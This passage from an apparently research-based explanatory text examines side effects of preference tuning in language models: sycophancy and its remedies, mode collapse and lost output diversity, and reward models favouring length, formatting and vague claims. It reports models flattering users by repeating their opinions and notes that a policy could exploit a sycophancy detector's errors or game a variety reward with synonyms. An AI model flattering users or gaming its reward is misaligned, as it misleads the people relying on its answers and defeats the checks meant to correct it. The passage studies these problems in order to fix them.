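An early remedy was to add SFT examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, using Google's PaLM models and versions that had undergone SFT on public task collections. That SFT had made the models more sycophantic, even without RLHF. The 8-billion-parameter version repeated users' opinions 26 per cent more often than its base model.

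To make the new examples, the researchers turned labelled data from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as that a film review was positive. An invented user then agreed or disagreed with each claim at random, and the example answer was always correct. They removed claims that the model got wrong even when no user opinion was included. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, the examples would only teach it to agree and disagree at random.

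After this training, models repeated users' opinions on questions without a correct answer 4.7 to 10.0 per cent less often. The larger models also stopped agreeing with absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when a user did. The smallest model instead always agreed with the false sums. The improvement on opinion questions appeared in survey questions about language technology, which were worded similarly to the training examples. Papadatos and Freedman point out that it did not extend to politics and philosophy.

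### A penalty on the reward

Another approach leaves the preference data alone and subtracts a penalty from the reward. Papadatos and Freedman replace the reward R with

R − λS

where S is a score for sycophancy and λ controls the size of the penalty. The score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the reward model's internal activity as it processes an answer. The researchers trained the probe on fewer than 400 examples labelled as sycophantic or not, and it classified 94 per cent of the held-out examples correctly. They set λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward did.

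They tested the new reward with best-of-N sampling on 300 poems, choosing from up to 32 comments on each. They measured the gap between the two percentages described above, for users who liked a poem and users who disliked it. As N grew, this gap widened with an ordinary reward model called UltraRM but narrowed with the penalty.

By contrast, choosing comments with Starling's reward model, which had learned only from AI preferences, reduced sycophancy even without a penalty. Adding the penalty reduced it further. The researchers suggest that the lack of human preferences or the model's smaller size may explain the difference, but they did not test either explanation.

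The experiment did not include reinforcement learning, and the researchers did not report whether the comments became less useful. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy trained against such a penalty could exploit the detector's systematic errors. For their own reward correction, they suggest one penalty for all prompts with a false claim, because calculating one for each prompt would take too much computation and might not carry over to new prompts.

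### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Both of these remedies need labelled examples. Mytsyk and colleagues instead used the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule designed for surveys in which nobody can check the answers. It rewards answers that are more common than respondents expected.

Here, the respondents are 64 answers that the model writes to the same true-or-false question, after a user has stated an opinion. Each answer comes with a prediction of how many respondents will choose "true". An answer that chooses option k earns

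log(sₖ / gₖ) + Σⱼ sⱼ log(qⱼ / sⱼ)

where sₖ is the share of the group choosing k, gₖ is the geometric mean of the group's predictions of that share, and qⱼ is this answer's own prediction for option j. The second part is zero if the prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise.

Suppose a user insists that a false claim is true, but 40 of the 64 answers still choose "false", and every answer includes a prediction of an even split. The first part of the score is then log(0.625/0.5) = 0.22 for "false" and log(0.375/0.5) = −0.29 for "true". The second part is the same for every answer, so training makes "false" more likely. If every answer agreed with the user and included a prediction that all would, each would score zero and the model would learn nothing from that question.

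The researchers trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, in this way and tested it on 100 questions. The share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23 to 4 per cent. They also tried other methods on the same model.

| Method | Answers changed by the user's opinion, after training | Gain in accuracy under pressure | Training computation (10¹⁷ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
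| Bayesian truth serum | 4% | 13 points | 9.37 |
| Reward for correct answers | 5% | 17 points | 6.85 |
| Synthetic examples, after Wei and colleagues | 1% | 22 points | 0.11 |

The synthetic examples did slightly better with about one eightieth of the computation but, unlike the truth serum, they needed the correct answers. Training on the same kind of question as the test may also have helped them.

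The truth serum's effect did not carry over reliably to other models. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size showed no reduction on this test with an ordinary prompt. All five models held their position longer when the user kept pushing back, but the gain was statistically significant for only three.

The theory behind the method also does not fully explain the results. When the researchers rewarded only the accuracy of the predictions, sycophancy still fell by 14 points, although that part of the score does not depend on which answer the model gives. They ran each experiment only once. The method also rewards answers that match the model's beliefs, so it would preserve a mistaken belief. The researchers have not tried it on open-ended work such as reviewing a forecast.

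### Collecting comparisons differently

Developers could also try to keep the preference for agreement out of the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest choosing a more representative group of annotators, then checking and reweighting the comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid. For example, a developer could give more weight to comparisons in which an annotator preferred a response that corrected a false claim to one that agreed with it.

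The preference for agreement was much weaker in Community Alignment than in the other two datasets, and the researchers suggest that the way the data was collected may explain this. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may simply pick the answer they like, while Community Alignment's annotators may think more about values. The researchers did not test this explanation, or train a model on reweighted data to see whether it became less sycophantic.

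Shapira and colleagues' conjecture suggests a simpler change, having someone other than the prompt's author judge the answers. A company collecting ratings on forecast reviews could ask a second analyst to rate them, without saying whose forecast it was or what the author thought of it. OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o update proposes giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This might help with forecasts, since a manager who liked a flattering review in January may change their mind once the sales figures arrive.

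### Overcorrection

A model that learns to resist users may also contradict those who are right. Papadatos and Freedman saw this risk when they built their probe. Their first examples, on matters of opinion, taught the probe to treat all agreement as sycophantic. They added questions with known answers so that agreeing with a correct user would not count against the model. But in their poetry examples, they still labelled positive comments as sycophantic whenever the user liked the poem, regardless of its quality. A penalty based on such examples could discourage deserved praise.

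Many sycophancy scores would not detect this fault. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used identifies unwarranted disagreement but does not count it towards the rate of inappropriate agreement, so a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score on that measure. Counting changed answers has a similar weakness. In two of the training runs by Mytsyk and colleagues, the model began giving the same answer to every question. Its answers no longer changed with the user's opinion, but its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

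A company can test for both faults by asking each question three times: once with no opinion from the user, once with a correct opinion and once with a wrong one. If the refund policy allows fourteen days, the assistant should agree with a user who says fourteen and correct one who says thirty.

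## Less variety between answers

Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ when someone samples the same prompt repeatedly. Both SFT and preference tuning can reduce it. If ten employees ask for a reply to the same late-order complaint, the company may be glad to get ten similar letters. But a marketing team that asks for twenty campaign ideas gains little from one idea worded twenty ways. Researchers call a severe loss of diversity "mode collapse", where a mode is an answer, or a kind of answer, to which the model gives a high probability.

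### Wording, meaning and different prompts

Answers can differ in wording without differing in meaning. A customer would take "We are sorry for the delay" and "Please accept our apologies for the late delivery" the same way, though they have few words in common. Answers can also be almost identical in wording and opposite in meaning, as with "We can refund you" and "We cannot refund you."

To measure variety in wording, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, counted the different runs of one to five tokens in a set of answers and adjusted the count for length. For meaning, they used a network that turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score for a set of answers is

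1 − (average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of answers)

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of two answers, and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. If three slogans have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8 and the score is 0.2.

Two sentences may have nearly the same embedding even if one says "can" and the other says "cannot". Kirk and colleagues therefore also measured logical variety, using a network that detects when one sentence implies or contradicts another. A set of answers scores higher if it contains more contradictions and fewer implications.

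All three measures can also be used to score variety across prompts. A model might write ten quite different replies to one complaint, yet answer every customer in the same style. To detect this, Kirk and colleagues took one answer to each of 500 prompts and scored them together. To measure variety within a prompt, they sampled 16 answers to each of the 500 prompts, scored each set of 16, and averaged the scores.

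Karouzos and colleagues add the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different answers a set contains. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. They note that automatic measures of variety still lag behind human judgement.

### Better summaries, but more alike

Kirk and colleagues made the foundational comparison of SFT and RLHF on these measures. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with summaries for SFT and about 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model. They then ran PPO with β = 0.05, and also tested best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model with the same reward model. For general instructions, they used existing SFT and RLHF models built from the same base model. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was better than a reference answer.

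The researchers tested how well the training carried over to unfamiliar inputs by giving the summarising models news articles instead of Reddit posts. RLHF still beat SFT, and best-of-16 beat both. Performance fell by similar amounts for all three, so RLHF was no more robust to the change than the other two.

RLHF did best on every set of general instructions. Its win rate fell about as much as SFT's on a moderately unfamiliar set, but much less than SFT's on instructions with several linked steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance. Business requests often have this form, so the result supports using RLHF for an office assistant.

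When the researchers sampled several summaries of the same post, the RLHF model's summaries varied much less than the SFT model's in both wording and meaning. The logical measure showed no meaningful difference. The RLHF model's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. Smaller experiments with another family of models, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

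Best-of-16 summaries were about as varied across posts as the SFT model's, or more so, which suggests that the reward model's scoring alone did not cause the loss of variety. The amount of optimisation may explain it. Best-of-16 moves the distribution of answers only about 1.8 nats from the SFT model, by the formula given earlier, and PPO may have moved it much further.

The finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In early tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF, so they concentrated on summaries. They suspect that their measures of variety work badly on long answers, and RLHF models tend to write longer ones. The experiment is good evidence that RLHF can reduce variety among short summaries, but it doesn't show whether the same happens with letters and campaign plans.

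### How a mild preference becomes near-certain

The ideal RLHF solution described earlier explains why variety should fall. For any two answers A and B to the same prompt, it gives

π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π₀(A) / π₀(B) ] · exp( (r_A − r_B) / β )

In the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r_A − r_B) equals the odds that people prefer A to B. Training therefore multiplies the SFT model's odds of giving A rather than B by these preference odds raised to the power 1/β.

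Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer slogan A and 30 per cent prefer slogan B, so the odds are 7 to 3. If the SFT model writes the two equally often, the ideal policy at β = 1 writes A 70 per cent of the time. At β = 0.25, the odds become (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, and the policy writes A 97 per cent of the time. Someone who asked for a slogan ten times would almost certainly see B at least once at β = 1, but would have a 28 per cent chance of seeing it at β = 0.25.

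How often the ideal policy writes A also depends on how often the SFT model writes it. These are the ideal policy's shares of A if people still prefer it 70 to 30.

| SFT model's share of A | Ideal policy, β = 1 | Ideal policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 77% |
| 50% | 70% | 97% |
| 90% | 95% | 99.6% |

Kirk and colleagues used β = 0.05. At that value, if the SFT model gives two answers equal probability and raters prefer one of them 70 to 30, the optimal policy would favor that answer by about 23 million to 1. Training usually stops long before the policy reaches those odds.

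#### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, focus on the β = 1 column. There, even with a perfect reward model, the policy matches people's preferences only if the SFT model writes both answers equally often, which real models seldom do. If the SFT model never writes B, no reward can make the policy write it. The paper uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy virtually ignores what a minority prefers.

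One example is a restaurant chain choosing between a new vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain's decision could depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, so an assistant that always picks the more popular dish gives it poor information. A model trained without any penalty would do this even if the split were 51 to 49.

To see how unevenly SFT models assign probability in practice, the researchers sampled pairs of answers from two models, with 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters. In most pairs, the SFT model gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length are the cause, because each additional token lowers an answer's probability.

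This is weak evidence that minority opinions disappear. A model can recommend the vegan dish in thousands of sentences, so any one of them can be far less likely than a sentence recommending the other dish, even if the model recommends both dishes equally often. A better test would compare the total probability of all the answers that recommend each dish.

Matching the proportions in which people prefer different answers is also the wrong aim for many requests. If 30 per cent of labelers choose a letter with the wrong refund period, a company would not want 30 per cent of its customers to receive that letter. Matching is suitable for questions of taste, or for a model that predicts how a company's customers would answer a survey.

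#### The size of β

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute more of the loss of variety to small values of β. With β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of only 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as an equally probable rival. A policy that puts all its probability on one answer is then the solution to the training objective, so better training would not restore variety. The title overstates the point a little, since the same analysis shows that a suitable β can keep several good answers likely.

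Equal rewards do not restore variety either. If two answers score the same, the ideal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities from before training, whatever the value of β. Such ties are common with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer scores 1. The researchers rewarded a small Qwen model equally for writing 1 or 2. All but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model writing only one number, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. Unless the model already wrote 1 almost every time before training, its answers became less varied than they would have been under the ideal policy.

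*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such results to the goal of maximising the average reward, which pushes a model towards collapse. The KL penalty counteracts this pressure but does not remove it, so a developer has to tune the penalty carefully.

Kirk and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 1 and found that larger penalties gave less varied and generally worse summaries. Under the formula, a larger β should have kept the policy closer to the SFT model and so preserved more variety. They do not explain why this did not happen. Developers therefore cannot count on recovering variety by raising β.

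### Labelers' taste for familiar text

The arithmetic so far assumes that people really do like one answer better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that labelers also favour whichever answer is more typical, even when both are equally good. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before, and that they tend to judge text that is easy to read as more truthful. The researchers call the result "typicality bias" and write the reward as

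r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x) + noise

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. They take π₀ from a base model, because a model trained to predict ordinary text gives typical text a high probability.

To test for the bias, they used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. People tended to rate the more typical answer in each pair as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both figures are very unlikely to be due to chance.

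Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A typical answer may be clearer or better organised, and a rater would be right to prefer it. The test shows that people favour typical text, but that preference may partly reflect good judgement.

Putting this reward into the ideal solution gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ · exp( r_true(x, y) / β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training simply raises their old probabilities to the power γ. Suppose two slogans are equally good, but the model writes the more familiar one 60 per cent of the time. With α = 0.5, its share rises to 65 per cent at β = 1, 77 per cent at β = 0.25 and 92 per cent at β = 0.1. (The value of α here is only an illustration, because the researchers estimated theirs from the average probability per token, not the probability of the whole answer.)

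Labelers' preference for familiar answers matters most for requests like slogans and campaign ideas, where many answers are about equally good and familiarity can decide between them. More accurate reward models would not fix the loss of variety, because a model that accurately predicts labelers' choices also reflects this preference.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Neither theory shows how much variety each stage removes in a modern training recipe. The best evidence comes from the April 2026 study by Karouzos and colleagues, who sampled 16 answers per prompt from 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. The study covered 15 tasks, including summarising, coding, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values.

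The models belong to three lines of training. Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers removed this reasoning before measuring. Models in the Instruct line answer directly. The six models in the third line went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. Each figure is the change in variety of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

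| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT removed more variety than any other training stage in both full lines, so preference tuning is probably not the main cause. The Think line's examples came from only two models, so the models trained on them probably learned a narrow range of answers. The Instruct line's examples came from a wider range of sources.

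The SFT figure for the Instruct line combines two rounds of SFT, because this line started from the Think line's SFT model, which had already lost 62 per cent of its variety. The Instruct line's own SFT restored 24 points, leaving a net loss of 38. The researchers credit the broader examples, but retraining a collapsed model on almost any new data might have restored some variety. The experiment does not show how the Instruct examples would have affected a fresh base model.

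The two DPO figures are also hard to compare because the Think line had little variety left for DPO to remove. Karouzos and colleagues consider this a more likely reason for the small loss than the difference in DPO data. A stage can therefore show a small loss because an earlier stage had already removed most of the variety.

These results are limited evidence about RLHF itself, because the reinforcement learning in all three lines used verifiable rewards, with no KL penalty and no human feedback. The 93 per cent shows that reinforcement learning need not destroy variety, but not that training on human preferences would preserve as much. Variety was also much of what these models kept from the base model, and keeping it reduced the quality of their answers. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems in one attempt, compared with 93 per cent for the final Think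 model. An AI judge rated their stories no higher than the base model's.

Other work supports the finding that SFT can reduce variety. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), a model given moderate SFT on mathematics had an average entropy of 0.184 per token (zero would mean it was always certain of the next token). Further SFT cut this to 0.024 but raised single-attempt accuracy only from 15.2 to 15.8 per cent. The heavily trained model also gained less from several attempts than the moderately trained one. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished answers, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently, so a developer who measured only one could attribute a loss of variety to the wrong training stage.

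#### The same idea in new words

Olmo 3's answers lost variety in meaning but not in wording. On story prompts, the Think line's score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Averaged over all the tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 different answers in 16 to about 1.8. A manager who skimmed such answers could easily mistake different wording for different ideas.

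This differs from Kirk's result, in which wording also became less varied. However, Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT on summaries, while Karouzos and colleagues compared each stage with the base model on many tasks. Still, a company that checks only for repeated phrases would miss the kind of loss found in Olmo 3.

Writing out the reasoning did not cause the loss of variety. When the researchers made the Think models answer directly, their accuracy fell by up to 32 per cent on the harder tasks, but their answers generally became no more varied.

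### Counting only the good answers

A base model's variety includes bad answers. If it replies to a request for a slogan with a shipping notice, half a recipe and a list of web links, it scores very well on every measure described so far. Shypula and colleagues therefore argue that variety is useful only among answers that meet some standard of quality. Their basic measure is

number of different valid answers / number of answers sampled

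In the programming tasks, an answer is valid if the program runs without error. Two valid programs count as the same if they return the same outputs for every test input, even if their code looks different. For 100 story prompts, an AI judge scored the stories' quality and how similar they were to each other.

Suppose a team samples 20 campaign ideas from each of two models. The SFT model produces 8 usable ideas, of which 6 are distinct, and the preference-tuned model produces 16, of which 9 are distinct. The tuned model's usable ideas are more repetitive, with 56 per cent distinct compared with 75 per cent for the SFT model, but they give the team 9 distinct ideas to choose from instead of 6.

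Shypula and colleagues found that the valid programs written by preference-tuned models varied less in what they did, but there were so many more of them that these models still produced more variety overall than both SFT and base models. The tuned models also did better on stories. These findings are a strong objection to reading Kirk's result as a loss for the user, at least if the user wants many usable options and can discard the duplicates.

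The answer depends on what counts as usable. Requiring only that a program run without error is a low standard, and an AI judge may give high ratings to the same conventional stories that labelers prefer. One version of the programming measure also counts a working program and a broken one as different, so broken programs can raise a model's variety score.

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On one set of programming problems, less than 10 per cent of the loss in variety remained, so training had mostly removed wrong answers. On mathematics, 57 to 64 per cent of the loss remained, and on a test of following precise instructions, 83 per cent did, so most of the loss in those cases was a narrowing among correct answers. Even so, an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

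### Which kind of variety a business needs

Refund replies should not vary in meaning. If the policy allows fourteen days, every answer should give that figure, and a company should test this by sampling many answers to the same question and looking for contradictions. Embedding scores are poorly suited to this test because "fourteen days" and "thirty days" may score as nearly identical. Variety in wording does little harm here, unless the company's lawyers have approved a particular sentence.

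An employee who asks an assistant the same question five times and gets the same answer learns very little about whether it is true. A common way to improve reliability is to sample several answers and keep the most frequent one. With 16 samples, this raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy on school mathematics by 24 points, but the final Think model's by only 0.4, because its 16 answers were nearly always the same. On questions that invite a common misconception, taking the most frequent answer made every model less accurate.

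Variety in campaign ideas should be measured by the number of different, usable ideas in a batch, as in the measure by Shypula and colleagues. A human should set the standard for "usable", because a general-purpose judge may reject an unusual idea that suits the brand. Counting different words would be misleading, since twenty slogans can be worded differently and all be about fast delivery.

Variety across prompts matters to a company that publishes a lot of text. A shop with 500 products needs only one description of each, so it doesn't need varied answers to the same prompt, but customers will notice if all 500 descriptions follow the same pattern. Switching to another assistant may not help. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found very similar answers to open-ended requests across a wide range of model families and sizes.

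### Remedies and their costs

#### Changing the prompt

The easiest remedy is to ask for several answers at once. *Verbalized Sampling* recommends requesting a probability with each one, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical joke every time, but a typical set of five jokes contains five different ones, so the same tendency produces variety. A user can also get less conventional answers by asking for ones with a probability below some threshold.

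In creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one piece at a time, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Human ratings improved by 25.7 per cent, and the researchers found no loss of factual accuracy or safety. The gains were larger with more capable models. A marketing team that already asks for a list of twenty ideas will probably gain less, because asking for a list already adds some variety.

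With this method, quality falls if the user asks for too many answers at once, so a long list needs several requests. The company also pays for answers that nobody will use. The model generates the probabilities as text, so a company should not treat them as forecasts of what customers would say.

This prompt's success is in some tension with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that developers cannot restore lost variety through changes at the time of use alone. Their evidence came from turning off the written reasoning, which is very different from using a different prompt. Much of the base model's variety evidently survives training, even if ordinary requests do not bring it out.

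Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, is more obvious but less promising. Karouzos and colleagues cite evidence that it cannot restore variety lost in training, and at high temperatures models produce incoherent text more often. *The Price of Format* (2025) links part of the loss to chat templates, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and reports that the loss persists even at high temperatures.

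#### Changing the reward

Developers can also reward variety during training, as *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) proposes. A good measure of variety is hard to choose because the model may find a shortcut to a high score. If the reward is for varied wording, the model could easily earn it by using synonyms, and Olmo 3 shows that wording can become more varied while the ideas become more alike.

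GX-Chen and colleagues avoid measuring variety at all. Their method, called MARA, picks out the answers in a batch whose reward is above a threshold and takes the one that the reference model finds most probable, z, as an anchor. Every other good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β [ log π₀(z) − log π₀(y) ]

A good answer that the reference model rarely writes gets a larger bonus. In the ideal solution, the bonus cancels the answer's lower starting probability, so all the good answers become equally likely. In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs with this reward produced models that wrote both numbers about equally often.

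The researchers also trained a small Qwen model on ordinary chat requests, using a reward model to score its answers. The table compares MARA with GRPO. Higher is better in every column, and the last column shows the score from a reward model not used in training.

| Model | Variety in wording | Variety in meaning | Distinct answers | Separate reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 | 1.17 |
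| After GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 | 1.32 |
| After MARA, better version | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 | 1.60 |

MARA's answers were better and more varied in wording. They also fell into more distinct kinds, although that gain is uncertain given the margins of error. But variety in meaning, measured with embeddings, fell as much as it did with GRPO. If the reward model scores a misleading slogan above MARA's threshold, training will also make that slogan as common as the good ones.

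Xiao and colleagues replace most of the KL penalty with a term that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several answers. Their 7-billion-parameter model came closer to the reward model's preferences, with a gap of 1.57 instead of 2.23 on their measure. In another of their comparisons, at β = 0.1, the drawbacks were longer answers, with average length rising from 131 to 256, and less predictable text. Entropy, their measure of variety, fell slightly from 0.92 to 0.90, so matching preferences more closely evidently does not guarantee more varied answers.

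*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy produces it. An answer then receives less reward as it becomes more common, so the policy should eventually produce answers in proportion to their original rewards. Two slogans with rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 would appear 70 and 30 per cent of the time. This preserves variety, but it also keeps mediocre answers, which would be unacceptable for refund letters.

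#### Changing the examples

Since SFT caused the largest losses in Olmo 3, the training examples are a sensible place to start. Karouzos and colleagues advise against taking all the example answers from one or two models. Examples from a broader range of sources cost more to collect and check, and may only delay the loss. The Think and Instruct lines were trained on very different examples, yet ended with 38 and 34 per cent of the base model's variety.

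A developer could also label each training example with the approach it takes, such as "humorous", "technical" or "customer story". A team could then get several kinds of campaign by changing the label, even if the trained model tended to give the same answer for any one label. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) applies a related idea to reinforcement learning by conditioning the model on a mode. But annotation takes work, and the model's range would depend on which labels the developer thought of.

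Kirk and colleagues suggest a simpler choice: using an SFT model where variety matters most, as in story writing. For a company, this would mean running a second model for brainstorming and accepting more unusable answers from it. The results of Shypula and colleagues suggest a preference-tuned model would often supply more good ideas from the same number of samples. The company should therefore compare how many usable ideas each model produces before paying for both.

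## Longer, more confident and more persuasive answers

Preference tuning can also reward answers for looking good. Length, neat formatting, a confident tone and a well-constructed argument often accompany good work, so a reward model can learn to score these features highly regardless of the answer's quality. The risk is greatest for people who read long reports and can check only a few of the claims.

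### How much of the gain was length

Answers usually get longer after RLHF, and early researchers mostly dismissed this as a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack uses votes on answers to technical questions. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers and was instructed to make one of them worse.

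The researchers sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the SFT and PPO models' answers within each bucket. The gain in reward at equal length is then

Σ_b w_b (R_b − S_b)

where w_b is the share of all answers that fall in bucket b, and R_b and S_b are the average rewards of the PPO and SFT answers in it. On WebGPT, PPO raised the average reward by 0.82, but by only 0.02 at equal length. Nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers.

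The next experiment replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. An answer of n tokens earned 1 − |n/T − 1|, where T is a target length. Language models prompted to imitate human annotators then compared the resulting model's answers with the SFT model's.

| Preferences | Average tokens, SFT to PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | PPO's win rate over SFT | Win rate with the length-only reward |
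|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons did no better than a reward based only on token count. But the judges did not simply choose the longer answer. On WebGPT, the length-only reward produced answers averaging 118 tokens. The longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48 per cent of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to add content instead. Without the penalty, the win rate on WebGPT fell to 53 per cent.

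In the preference data, the longer answer won only 56 to 63 per cent of pairs. The WebGPT reward model relied on length much more heavily, and its scores for answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with their length. The reward models learned very little from most comparisons, and the ones they learned easily were mostly those in which the longer answer had won.

#### Shorter answers and fairer tests

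No single fix worked on all three datasets. A larger KL penalty or rescaled rewards usually shortened the answers, but the answers were still longer than the SFT model's and won fewer comparisons than those from ordinary PPO. Subtracting a penalty for length often stopped the reward from rising.

Balancing the preference data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often helped on Stack but not on WebGPT. On Stack, it cut the average answer to 148 tokens, below the SFT model's 203, and the new answers beat ordinary PPO's 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, it left the reward model only 52.6 per cent accurate, barely better than guessing. Balancing helps if the comparisons contain something other than length that the reward model can learn.

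Length also distorts the tests that compare finished models. The AlpacaEval scores quoted earlier for Olmo 3 include a correction for this that Dubois and colleagues published in 2024. It fits a formula to the judge's choices, with one term for the difference in length, then calculates the win rate with that term set to zero. Suppose a model wins 60 per cent of comparisons, which is log-odds of 0.41, and length accounts for 0.30 of that. The corrected log-odds are 0.11, which is a win rate of 53 per cent. The correction does not remove any advantage from headings or bold text.

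A longer report gives its reader more to check. If each claim independently has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, a report with 10 claims has a 74 per cent chance of being free of errors, and a report with 30 claims has only a 40 per cent chance. A manager can set a word limit in the request, and should use the same limit when comparing assistants.

### Lists, bold text and vague claims

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made pairs of answers that differed in only one formatting feature. GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, preferred the version with bold text 89.5 per cent of the time, the one with emojis 87 per cent and the one with a list 76 per cent. In separate preference data, people also favoured longer answers, bold text and lists, but usually less strongly, and they did not share GPT-4's preference for emojis.

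The researchers then tested how little data could create such a bias. They removed every example containing lists from a preference dataset, and the resulting reward model was almost neutral, choosing the version with a list 51 per cent of the time. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. Adding about 500 pairs at most, equal to 0.7 per cent of the data, raised the preference for lists to 77.5 per cent. Adding a fifth as many raised it to 71.5 per cent.

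The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for ordinary datasets. After the filtering, the added pairs were the only evidence about lists, and all of them favored lists, whereas real data also contain bad answers with lists. Still, a company that adds a few hundred comparisons from a manager who likes bullet points could shift its assistant's style more than it intended.

The starting model, a finished Llama assistant, already used many lists and much bold text, and DPO made it use more, even when the reward model was trained on the filtered data. Filtering also discards many useful comparisons. A reward model that scores several qualities separately did better on some features. Lists won 50.5 per cent of the time, but bold text still won 98 per cent of the time.

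People may prefer lists because they are easier to read, so a preference for formatting is not always a fault. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore compared models' choices with people's. They had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more structured, vaguer, more flattering or fuller of jargon, while trying to leave everything else unchanged. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers.

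The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5 per cent of the time and the more verbose one 60.1 per cent. The preference for structure is stronger but less worrying, because people usually made the same choice. The models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15 per cent of the pairs for structure, but on more than half of those for vagueness and for jargon. People rejected the vague or jargon-heavy answer much more often than the reward models did.

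Part of the cause was in the training data. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4 per cent of the time, perhaps because experts' answers tend to be both technical and good. The reward models turned this slight preference into a strong one.

To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took rejected answers, rewrote them to add the unwanted feature, and trained the reward models to keep rejecting them. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, with almost no change in accuracy on a standard test. It fell by only 3.4 points for length and rose by 4.7 for structure, where the models had already matched people's taste. The researchers did not train an assistant with the corrected reward models, so the benefit to readers is uncertain.

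Vagueness is the most harmful of these habits in a business report, because nobody can check a vague claim. "Demand remains robust in key segments" is consistent with almost any sales figures, while "Orders from German hospitals rose 4 per cent in the third quarter" is more useful because it can be checked and found false. A reader can ask the assistant to rewrite each main conclusion with a number, a date and a source, to find out which conclusions it can't support with specifics.

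### How to measure calibration

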